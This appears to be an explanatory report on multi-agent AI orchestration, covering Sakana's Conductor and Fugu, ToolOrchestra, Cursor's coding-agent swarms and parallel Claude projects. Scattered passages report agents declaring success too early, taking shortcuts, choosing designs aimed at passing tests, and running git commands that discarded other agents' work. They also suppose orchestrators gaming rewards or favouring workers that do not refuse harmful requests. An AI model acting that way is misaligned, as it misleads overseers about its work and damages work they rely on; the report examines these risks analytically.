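The third list lets the Conductor arrange different kinds of teamwork. If two workers get no earlier results and a third gets all of them, the first two make independent attempts and the third can compare them. If every worker gets all earlier results, each builds on the work before it. Nielsen and colleagues also tried letting the Conductor pick individual earlier results, but this gave no clear improvement over "all" or "none".

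The Conductor has only a number for each worker, so it cannot use the workers' reputations. It has to learn each worker's strengths from results, for example that Model 2 is good at planning.

### How the Conductor learned to plan

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Training took 200 rounds. In each round, the Conductor wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, and the workers carried them out. A plan scored 0 if the program could not read it, 0.5 if the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the final answer was right.

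The training method, GRPO, compares each plan with the other plans for the same problem. It gives a plan the score

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If half of the 64 plans give a right answer and half give a wrong one, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The successful plans score +1 and the others −1, and training makes plans like the successful ones more likely. Each plan is compared only with other plans for the same problem, so it gets no credit merely because the problem was easy.

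This reward does not depend on cost. If all 64 plans for a problem succeed, none scores above average, so the Conductor learns nothing from that problem, even if one plan made a single cheap call and another made five expensive ones. Its plans still averaged only three steps, perhaps because each extra worker might spoil a right answer.

Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but did not have workers check each other. By the end, it often started with a planner, told workers to share their reasoning, and had later workers verify or improve the result. It typically used one or two steps for general-knowledge questions and three or four for programming problems.

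It also learned which model should do which job. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, results were best when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 planned the solution and GPT-5 wrote the final code. Using GPT-5 as the planner gave much worse results. On some tasks in BigCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-5 was a poor final checker because it ignored strict formatting rules. Giving that job to a much smaller open model fixed the problem.

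The wording of the instructions mattered mainly for programming. When Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that sent every worker the same instruction, to solve the user's question, it scored 58.6 percent on LiveCodeBench instead of 64.3. On the other three types of problem, the difference was less than a percentage point.

### The Conductor's results

In the main comparison, workers could reason for as long as their settings allowed. The baselines are strong because the team used the highest score it could find for each worker, including scores from public leaderboards.

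| Test | Conductor (%) | Best worker (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 99.4 | 99.0 (GPT-5) | 0.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 94.1 | 93.5 (GPT-5) | 0.6 |
| RLPR, general reasoning | 44.8 | 42.2 (GPT-5) | 2.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.9 | 82.9 (GPT-5) | 1.0 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 2.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 37.9 | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.4 |
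| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 74.8 (GPT-5 for everything) | 2.5 |

The Conductor's lead is under one point on three of the tests. AIME has 30 questions, so a 2.5-point lead there is less than one question. The lead on GPQA Diamond is about five questions out of 198. Using the best worker for each test would have averaged 75.8, so about 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point average lead could have come from choosing the best worker for each test. The Conductor also used about three worker calls per question, while the single models used one.

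Nielsen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison under equal limits. Each worker call could produce at most 4,096 tokens, and every model used its lowest reasoning setting. On the four types of problem used in training, the averages were:

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Conductor | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with five times the output limit | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, revising its answer up to five times | 64.5 |
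| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one answer | 64.1 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, in which all seven workers answer and one combines the answers | 62.1 |
| RouterDC | 52.4 |

This is good evidence that the Conductor's gains don't come only from extra calls, because the models that revised their answers had more calls available. But the limits also help the Conductor, whose lead on AIME was 20 points with them and 2.5 points without them. A planner, a solver and a checker working in turn probably supply some of the reasoning that no worker was allowed to do alone. The Conductor's advantage should therefore be smaller for customers who don't restrict their models' reasoning.

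The Conductor cost 2.4 cents per question, while a rival system called MASRouter cost 1.3 cents, although MASRouter used more tokens and scored 15 points lower. These figures, reported by Nielsen and colleagues, contradict their claim that every rival system except RouterDC costs more to run than the Conductor.

Most of the Conductor's gain over GPT-5 came from mixing different models. On the three tests not used in training, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6 percent. The Conductor averaged 69.8 percent when GPT-5 did every worker's job and 72.9 percent with its full pool of models. These results fit the finding by Fu and colleagues that teams of copies of one model seldom beat a single agent.

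In the second experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the Conductor's job without special training. GPT-5 did badly when it could choose from all seven workers, because it gave important jobs, such as the final check, to weak ones. With only the three strongest workers, Gemini averaged 71.6 percent on four tests and the Conductor 75.6. Nearly all of that gap came from LiveCodeBench; Gemini equalled the Conductor on AIME and was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond. Training seems to have mainly taught the Conductor which workers to use for programming problems.

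OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the three strongest workers with better models, so the scores are out of date. What a Conductor learned about the old workers' strengths may also not apply to the new ones.

### Fugu: a new choice at every turn

Fugu comes in two versions. The faster one, also called Fugu, sends each request to a single worker. It builds on TRINITY, an earlier Sakana system that picked a worker and gave it one of several roles. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains that this version dropped the roles to save time.

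In Fugu, a small language model reads the conversation so far. A small component attached to it, the selection head, converts the model's internal state into one score for each worker. Fugu uses these scores to pick a worker without writing any text itself, so the choice adds little delay. Sakana trained only the selection head and a small set of scaling factors in the language model.

In the first stage of training, every worker tried each question several times. Sakana averaged each worker's results and converted the averages into target shares with a formula called softmax:

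share of worker *j* = exp(*s*<sub>j</sub> / τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>k</sub> / τ).

Here *s*<sub>j</sub> is worker *j*'s average score, and τ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the shares favour the best worker. Suppose one worker always gets a question right, scoring 1.0, and two others get it right half the time, scoring 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are e<sup>2</sup> = 7.39 for the best worker and e<sup>1</sup> = 2.72 for each of the others, for a total of 12.83. The target shares are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. At a temperature of 0.1, the best worker's share would be 0.99.

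Sakana trained the selection head to match these soft targets. With hard targets, only the best worker would get credit, so a worker that succeeds half the time would count the same as one that always fails, and the choice between two equally good workers would be arbitrary. Soft targets avoid both problems, but like the Conductor's reward they leave out price, so a cheap worker and an expensive one with the same score get the same share.

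Single questions do not show how well a model edits files or reacts when a command fails. For the second stage, Sakana built whole coding tasks from sessions in tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Fugu chose a worker at every turn and received a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end. Nobody could easily label which worker should have acted on, say, turn 12, so Sakana used an evolutionary method that needs no such labels:

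1. Make many slightly different copies of Fugu by adding random changes to its adjustable numbers.
2. Run each copy on whole tasks several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. Average the changes from the most successful copies, giving the best ones the most weight, and start the next round from the result.

The method also adapts the size of the random changes as it goes. Sakana found this stage more stable than continuing with labelled examples.

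Fugu can switch models from one turn to the next. In one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, GPT-5.5 set up the project and began merging two versions of a program. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the earlier work and solved the task. Such switches lose the stored computations that GitHub's Auto tries to keep.

### How Fugu-Ultra plans

The slower version, Fugu-Ultra, uses the Conductor's method with newer workers, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It writes plans of up to five steps and learned from the same rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Unlike the original Conductor, it also trained on long tasks in which workers use tools.

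Tools make sharing information more complicated. When a system has only one agent, the result of a tool call can only go back to that agent. In Fugu-Ultra, any worker can call a tool, so the system has to record which worker made the call and which step it was working on.

When workers could see each other's tool calls, the first worker to act tended to set the direction for the others, a problem Sakana calls "orchestration collapse". Workers on the same plan therefore see each other's results only if the plan allows it. When the user sends another request, the new workers can see tool calls from earlier plans, so they don't have to find the same files again.

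In another Terminal-Bench task, this separation helped catch a false success. GPT-5.5 built a package server, tested it and received a response. Fugu-Ultra then prompted Opus 4.8 to list the risks, and Opus found that the response had come from a different server left running by mistake. GPT-5.5 used this finding to finish the task. Sakana chose this example to illustrate the system, so it does not show how often such checks succeed.

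### Fugu's results and their baselines

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three main workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult questions in many fields | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
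| CharXiv Reasoning, questions about charts | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking, customer service | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2, finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
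| Average | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

GPT-5.5, the best of the three workers overall, averaged 70.5. Fugu-Ultra averaged 3.9 points more than GPT-5.5, but only 1.5 points more than using the best worker for each test would have, which is almost the same lead as the original Conductor had. Fugu averaged less than the best worker for each test, almost entirely because of SWE-bench Pro. Sending every SWE-bench Pro task to Opus 4.8 might have gained Fugu ten points.

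Small differences between Fugu's scores and its workers' are uncertain, because Sakana tested Fugu itself but took most of the workers' scores from their suppliers or public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, a supplier may have used different software to give its model files and tools.

Sakana ran some smaller comparisons under identical conditions. In one, each system spent about 14 hours improving a program that trains a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had the best average result over three runs, but its lead over the next system was smaller than the variation between runs. In another, systems wrote rules for finding the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 out of 1 and the best single model scored 0.642. This gap is more convincing, though the test had only 25 pages.

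Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes Fugu-Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5. That is fair on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable led by about two points, but Fable led by more than six points on SWE-bench Pro.

### Adding cost and preference to the reward

An orchestrator can learn to take price into account if its trainers include price in the reward. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Orchestrator to use web search, a code interpreter, and other models. Orchestrator chooses one tool or model, reads the result, and then chooses again, for up to 50 turns, without writing a full plan first.

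A wrong answer earns no reward. The reward for a right answer is a weighted sum of correctness, low cost, speed and the use of particular tools. The user's preferences set the weights, and the training program rescales each measure to between 0 and 1 within a batch of attempts. Suppose three attempts succeed at costs of 2, 6 and 10 cents, and a fourth fails at a cost of 5 cents. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on low cost, the successful attempts earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and the failed one earns 0.

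The weights can also express preferences that aren't about money. For example, a user worried about privacy might prefer searching local files to searching the web. However, the formula counts calls to the preferred tool, so an orchestrator could increase its reward by calling that tool unnecessarily.

Orchestrator scored 37.1 percent on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5 with search and code tools scored 35.1. On FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning, the scores were 76.3 and 74.0. Orchestrator cost an average of 9.2 cents per question on these two tests, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5. Su and colleagues also report that Orchestrator scored 80.2 on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, and GPT-5 scored 77.7. But OpenAI had reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5 on that test, and Su and colleagues could not reproduce it.

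As in Sakana's tests, untrained orchestrators chose models badly. When GPT-5 could call other models, it relied heavily on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 21.2 percent. An untrained Qwen3-8B instead sent too much work to GPT-5.

### Planning everything in advance or step by step

The Conductor fixes its plan before any worker has answered, whereas Orchestrator adjusts after every result. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much accuracy can be lost by planning in advance. The study gave models 650 office procedures that use tools such as Slack and Jira. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow, including branches and loops, which then ran without further model calls. In the other, the model received each result before choosing its next action.

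Working step by step was more accurate for every model, but it took 23 times as many model calls and 3.6 times as many output tokens on average. The accuracy gap has narrowed from 41 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, which scored 59.9 percent with a complete plan and 68.4 percent step by step. These scores combine whether the model followed the correct sequence of actions and whether it produced the right effects.

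Most failures that revision could repair came from small details. If a workflow creates a Jira ticket and then posts its number on Slack, a plan written in advance has to specify where in Jira's reply the number will appear. A model working step by step can read the reply before writing the Slack message. When eight models were given the results of running their plans and allowed to rewrite them, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average. In the three models that Liu and colleagues analysed in detail, 93 percent of the gain came from repairing invalid plans. Checking plans for errors before running them achieved three quarters of that gain.

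The gap in AgentOrch probably overstates the Conductor's loss, because AgentOrch tests one model planning tool calls, while the Conductor's workers are models. A worker told to "implement the algorithm described by the previous agent" can adapt to whatever that agent wrote.

Still, replanning helped the Conductor too. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that could read the final answer and either accept it or write a second plan. Its score on BigCodeBench rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent under the equal limits. It gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini in response to GPT-5's weak results on that benchmark.

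A compromise is to plan one stage at a time. In *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the steps towards it, runs independent steps in parallel, and then sets the next goal. This method scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest rival across seven tests.

Planning in advance lets a person read the complete plan and stop it before any worker acts, an advantage for oversight that none of these scores measure. This may not matter for a refund, but for changes to a company's customer database, the chance to review the plan could justify losing several points of accuracy.

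### What a reward for the final answer leaves out

The Conductor's reward does not depend on how it instructs its workers, as long as the program can read the plan. In the refund example, suppose the Conductor, without having anyone look up the date, told the policy worker that the headphones had arrived within the last 30 days. If the guess were right, this plan would earn the same reward as one that included the lookup. A wrong answer earns 0.5 whether it is harmless or would send money to a stranger.

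The Conductor's published plans show no sign that it misleads workers. But its good instructions are a by-product of training, and it may not keep giving them on tasks where bad instructions also produce acceptable answers.

E³-Orch gives more detailed feedback. During training, it returns to a decision, tries alternatives from the same point, and compares how often each leads to a right answer. A decision that succeeds in its only trial scores about 0.83 for performance, while one that succeeds in all four trials scores 0.996 because the evidence is stronger. This identifies which decisions helped, but the feedback still depends on the final answer, the cost and whether the plan could run, so it would not penalise an unsupported claim that happened to help.

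Feedback on individual messages is rare. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 84 works and found only one that explicitly estimated how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message. Zhang also found no reinforcement-learning method that trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

Rewarding task success could also favour less cautious workers. If one worker refuses a dangerous request and another completes it, the refusal counts as a failure, so the orchestrator may learn to prefer the second worker. There is no evidence that Fugu does this. A buyer could test for it by comparing how often Fugu and each of its workers alone refuse the same harmful requests.

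The Conductor's mistakes are easier to find because an engineer with access to the logs can read the instructions it wrote for each worker. Fugu's selection head produces only numbers, so a log might show that it gave Opus 4.8 a score of 0.6 and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.3, but not why.

### What customers can see and exclude

Fugu's customers have less information than that engineer. The Executive Brief's *Sakana’s Fugu routes around Claude Fable 5 export limits* reports that Sakana treats which models it uses and how it coordinates them as proprietary, so users do not see the routing. Sakana's technical report names three main worker models, but a customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell which one produced it. By contrast, Anthropic's app labels an answer when Fable's request is passed to another model.

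This matters most when the request contains confidential information. A law firm that uploads a contract may need to know which of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI received the text. Sakana AI's *Privacy Policy* allows it to share personal data with the companies that provide its infrastructure and other services. Sakana may also use personal data to train its models unless users opt out.

Customers can exclude models from Fugu's pool. Sakana offers this option to teams with privacy or legal requirements, but its announcement mentions it only for Fugu, not for Fugu-Ultra. The firm could exclude models from a supplier it does not trust, but it still would not know which of the remaining models had read the contract.

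Fugu was not available in the European Union or the wider European Economic Area at launch, and was still unavailable there in September 2026. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* attributes this to continuing work to comply with GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and other European rules, but does not name the rules that cause difficulty. One likely problem is that GDPR gives people rights to information about who receives their personal data, which is harder to provide when the recipients change with every request.

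### Independence from any one supplier

Sakana's main argument for a pool is that no company or country should depend on one supplier for important services. When Fugu came out in June 2026, US export controls were keeping Fable offline, so a business that had built its software around Fable had to find a replacement immediately. Sakana promises that if a supplier withdraws a model, Fugu will send that model's work to other models, and the customer's software will not need to change.

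The Conductor experiments give this promise some support. Nielsen and colleagues briefly retrained the Conductor on random selections of workers. When it was then given only the commercial models, it performed as well as before, and when given only the open ones, it scored almost 10 percent higher than Claude Sonnet 4 under the equal limits. Adding a model to Fugu may take more work, because the selection head has one output for each worker and would need training on when to select the new one.

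But Fugu's three named workers all come from American companies, so a broader US restriction could remove all of them at once. Sakana plans to add open models and its own, which would reduce this risk. Customers also come to depend on Sakana instead of a model supplier, and Sakana's service could fail or become more expensive. A company with the necessary staff could avoid depending on Sakana by running an open orchestrator and making its own agreements with suppliers.

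Sakana also advertises Fugu as a way to get the best performance "without the risk of export controls". Fable was never in Fugu's pool, so using Fugu did not break the controls. Fugu does show a limit of controlling models one at a time, because restricting a model for its capabilities achieves little if a team of unrestricted models can match them. Fugu-Ultra's published scores do not settle whether it matched Fable in this way, because they do not cover the browser attacks and similar tasks that made Fable a concern. A regulator would have to test the combined system on those tasks and retest it whenever Sakana changed the pool.

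## Cursor's coding agents: many writers on one shared project

Around the start of 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents build a web browser together. Unlike the Conductor's workers, which take turns and pass their results on as text, Cursor's agents all worked at once and changed the same files, so one agent could overwrite another's work without either detecting it.

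Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, tried several designs before one could run for a week without help. Lin gave a first account in January in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and added the details soon afterwards in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

### How an update gets lost

Suppose several agents keep their task list in one shared file. To claim a task, an agent reads the file, adds its name and saves the whole file.

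| Time | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shared file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the file | | Parser: free. Fonts: free |
| 10:01 | | Reads the file | Parser: free. Fonts: free |
| 10:02 | Claims the parser and saves | | Parser: Agent 1. Fonts: free |
| 10:03 | | Claims the fonts and saves | Parser: free. Fonts: Agent 2 |

Agent 2's copy was older than Agent 1's claim, so saving it erased the claim. Neither agent got an error message, and a third agent may now start on the parser too. Programmers call this a lost update. Sarkar (2026) reproduced it in *Before the Pull Request* with two agents that each set a title and added a different label to the same record. A tracker that stored whole records in a file kept one agent's version and silently dropped the other's.

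A lock prevents this by letting only one agent use the file at a time. Agent 1 would take the lock before reading and release it after saving, and Agent 2 would have to wait.

With optimistic concurrency, agents don't wait for each other. Any agent can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since that agent last read it. Agent 2's save at 10:03 would fail, so it would read the file again, find Agent 1's claim, and save a list containing both claims. The method works well if collisions are rare, but if 20 agents read the same version and all try to save, one succeeds and 19 have to start again.

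A system can also combine the two changes. *Contract-Coding* (2026) describes agents that build software from a shared specification. If one agent adds a width to a component and another adds a colour, the system keeps both. But combining changes does not help if the two agents set different widths.

### Equal agents

Lin first asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser, then repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of the work and often reported success far too early. He then tried a group of agents with equal status, which claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock.

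The agents held the lock for too long or didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking it at all. More prompting didn't help. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

That slowdown shows how heavily the agents used the lock. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so if each agent needs it for a third of its working time, a group of any size can do at most three agents' work. If waiting for the lock was the only cause of the slowdown, Cursor's agents must have held it for between a third and half of the time they weren't waiting.

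Lin switched to optimistic concurrency, which was simpler and removed most of the waiting. The agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they worked for long periods without real progress. No agent was responsible for the hard parts of the browser, and a large change was more likely to collide with another agent's.

### From one planner to a tree of planners

Lin next gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of it and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the round ended.

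Lin therefore merged the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously, and dropped the judge. The merged agent had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, review and merge the results, and decide when the project was finished. It began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can appoint subplanners of its own. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report with its results, concerns and any departures from the instructions.

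Lin also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. The workers merged their own changes instead. When every change had to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Once Lin allowed small errors, they appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. Lin suggested keeping a separate version for release, which an agent would regularly clean up.

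In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, around 300 on each machine. Over the week, they made 10 million tool calls and wrote more than a million lines of code.

Lin also found that GPT-5.2 kept its focus on very long tasks, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding. Lin attributed this to the agents' instructions, which covered much more than code, such as how to work for days without a user's feedback. He gave no measurements for these comparisons.

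### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after Cursor published the browser, called FastRender, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. Lin's tolerance for small errors may explain this. Even if agents fix each error within a few changes, new errors can appear fast enough that no version is free of them. Still, Cursor had published the code without the final clean-up that Lin later recommended.

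Cursor soon fixed the build. Willison then ran the browser and reported, in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that pages were legible and looked mostly correct, apart from obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

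The code would be hard to develop further. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5 percent of systems the company sees. A typical change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company, which sells software for measuring code quality, also estimated that people would have needed about 110 years of combined work to write that much code. Static analysis does not show how well the browser displays pages, but the low maintainability score makes the number of lines a poor measure of progress.

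embedding-shapes then built a basic browser in three days with a single agent. It had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries, as Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reported. This browser was less ambitious, and a skilled programmer guided the agent throughout, so it is not a direct test of one agent against many. It does show that displaying a few ordinary pages did not require a swarm.

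### Sixteen Claudes without a planner

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported success with a flat team much like the one Lin had abandoned. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The team had no orchestrator, and each agent chose its own next task.

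An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. The file served as a lock, and the agent deleted it when it had finished. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project and uploaded changes through Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Git rejects an upload if the shared version has changed since the agent last updated its copy, an approach called optimistic concurrency. An agent that tried to claim a task another had just taken had to download the newer version, where it found the claim and picked another task.

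This probably worked mainly because an agent could keep its claim on one part of the compiler for hours without blocking work on the others, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same lock. Git also checked every upload, whether or not the agent had followed the rules. Carlini also used a newer model, which may have helped. The number of agents does not explain the different results, since Cursor's locks had failed with only 20.

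The compiler's tests gave the agents hundreds of separate problems to choose from and showed which ones were already solved. Sarkar's simulation suggests that the second part matters. He used 32 simple programs in place of language models and measured how much of their completed work repeated a teammate's:

| Arrangement | Repeated work | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
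| Locks only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but without a record that the task is finished, another agent can repeat it later.

Carlini's arrangement broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one large task that either succeeds or fails, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

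Carlini divided the work again using GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it failed, the program recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. For example, with one faulty file among 64, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in six more builds. Because the agents tested different selections, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. They later needed another method to find pairs of files that failed only in combination.

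After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build Linux for three types of processor. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, but still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, judged it a competent textbook design, but thought some choices were aimed at passing the tests and would not work well on other programs. Agents without a planner rely partly on the tests for direction, so a gap in the tests misleads all of them.

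Agents that share one working copy can disrupt each other's work even when each has claimed a separate task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic used parallel Claudes to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Each agent had its own files to translate, but one ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, and another ran one that deletes them. Both commands affected every agent's work. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, banned the commands and split 64 agents among four separate copies.

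### Cursor's second swarm

In January, Lin wrote that workers could merge their own changes and handle conflicts themselves. By July, he had changed his mind. He reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers are bad at resolving conflicts and usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now settles each conflict.

Lin compared the old and new swarms by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the test suite that Cursor used to score them. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 changes in two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before he paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80 percent of the tests.

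Much of that improvement came from making fewer changes. The old swarm made changes about 70 times as fast, so the new one must have made only about 1,000 in its first two hours. If it continued at that pace, up to half of its changes could still have caused a conflict. The new swarm mainly avoided duplicate work. It split the database into nine packages, while the old one had used 54, including three for the same query language, because planners had unknowingly built the same thing in different ways. The new swarm's planners make the design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents, and must not give two subplanners the same decision to make.

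Research from later in the year supports preventing conflicts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared warnings about conflicts with a planner that scheduled the work to avoid them. Across nine scripted scenarios, the agents succeeded in one without coordination, in four with warnings and in all nine with the planner. When agents worked at the same time, the warnings came only after the edits had been made.

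Better merging helps much less. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents that did not know about each other succeeded 54 percent of the time on complementary tasks with ordinary merging. On contradictory tasks, they succeeded 14 percent of the time with ordinary merging and 16 percent when a model combined their changes. With open models, the best parallel arrangement reached 28 percent on contradictory tasks, compared with 60 percent when one agent finished and handed over to another.

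Lin also tested which models suited each role. All four combinations eventually passed every SQLite test, at very different costs, which The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists in full:

| Planners | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |

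Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large project need an expensive model, and that cheaper ones can follow its detailed instructions. Composer is Cursor's own model, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to the models' prices, but the GPT-5.5 run also used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion, so a large part of the saving came from using fewer tokens.

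The planner affects how many tokens the workers need. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but its workers used several times as many tokens to reach the same result.

### When the plan is wrong

A mistake at the top of the hierarchy can reach every worker. Lin first instructed the browser agents to implement web standards without saying which parts mattered most, and they spent time on features that few sites use. An early version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. He also didn't specify which outside libraries the agents could use, so they adopted several for jobs he had wanted them to do themselves. These mistakes began with Lin, but a root planner's bad decision would spread in the same way.

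A worker that thought the structure was wrong could say so in its report, but only after finishing its task, and only to the planner that had assigned it. By then, hundreds of other workers might have built on the same structure. Lin could stop a run but couldn't correct the plan partway through, because the system accepted no new instructions during a run.

The second swarm gives agents more freedom to challenge a design. An agent can make a small change to a core part of the program, even outside its own task, and leave a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and agents that hit those errors read the comment and adapt their own work. Workers can fix the program's structure this way, but not a planner's misunderstanding of the goal.

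Another protection, which takes less work, is to test the plan before giving it to all the agents. For the Bun translation, Sumner and Claude wrote a rulebook and tried it on three files before applying it to all 1,448. According to Anthropic, the trial revealed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the project. When reviewers later kept finding the same mistake, the team corrected the rule and had the agents redo the affected files. Sumner also read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and had Claude change their workflow when something went wrong. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite before release, and the team has since fixed 19 faults that the tests had missed.

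## MemClaw: a memory that many agents read and write

MemClaw is a commercial service that stores facts for groups of agents to share. Agents in a company may share facts about customers, prices and policies for months, whereas Cursor's agents shared files only for the length of one project. Compilers and tests caught many of the mistakes Cursor's agents made, but a compiler can't detect an error in facts like these. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes how MemClaw works and reports a test of the live service.

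### Four ways a shared memory fails

| Failure | Example | Mechanism against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage: a fact reaches an agent that should not have it | A customer-support agent finds billing notes meant only for finance agents | Scope: each record has a label for who may read it |
| Stale propagation: agents go on using an outdated fact | One agent updates a shipping address, and another still uses the old one | Propagation: updates reach every agent entitled to them |
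| Contradiction persistence: conflicting facts stay side by side | A search returns two incompatible preferences for the same customer | Time: a newer record replaces the older one, which stays in the store marked as outdated |
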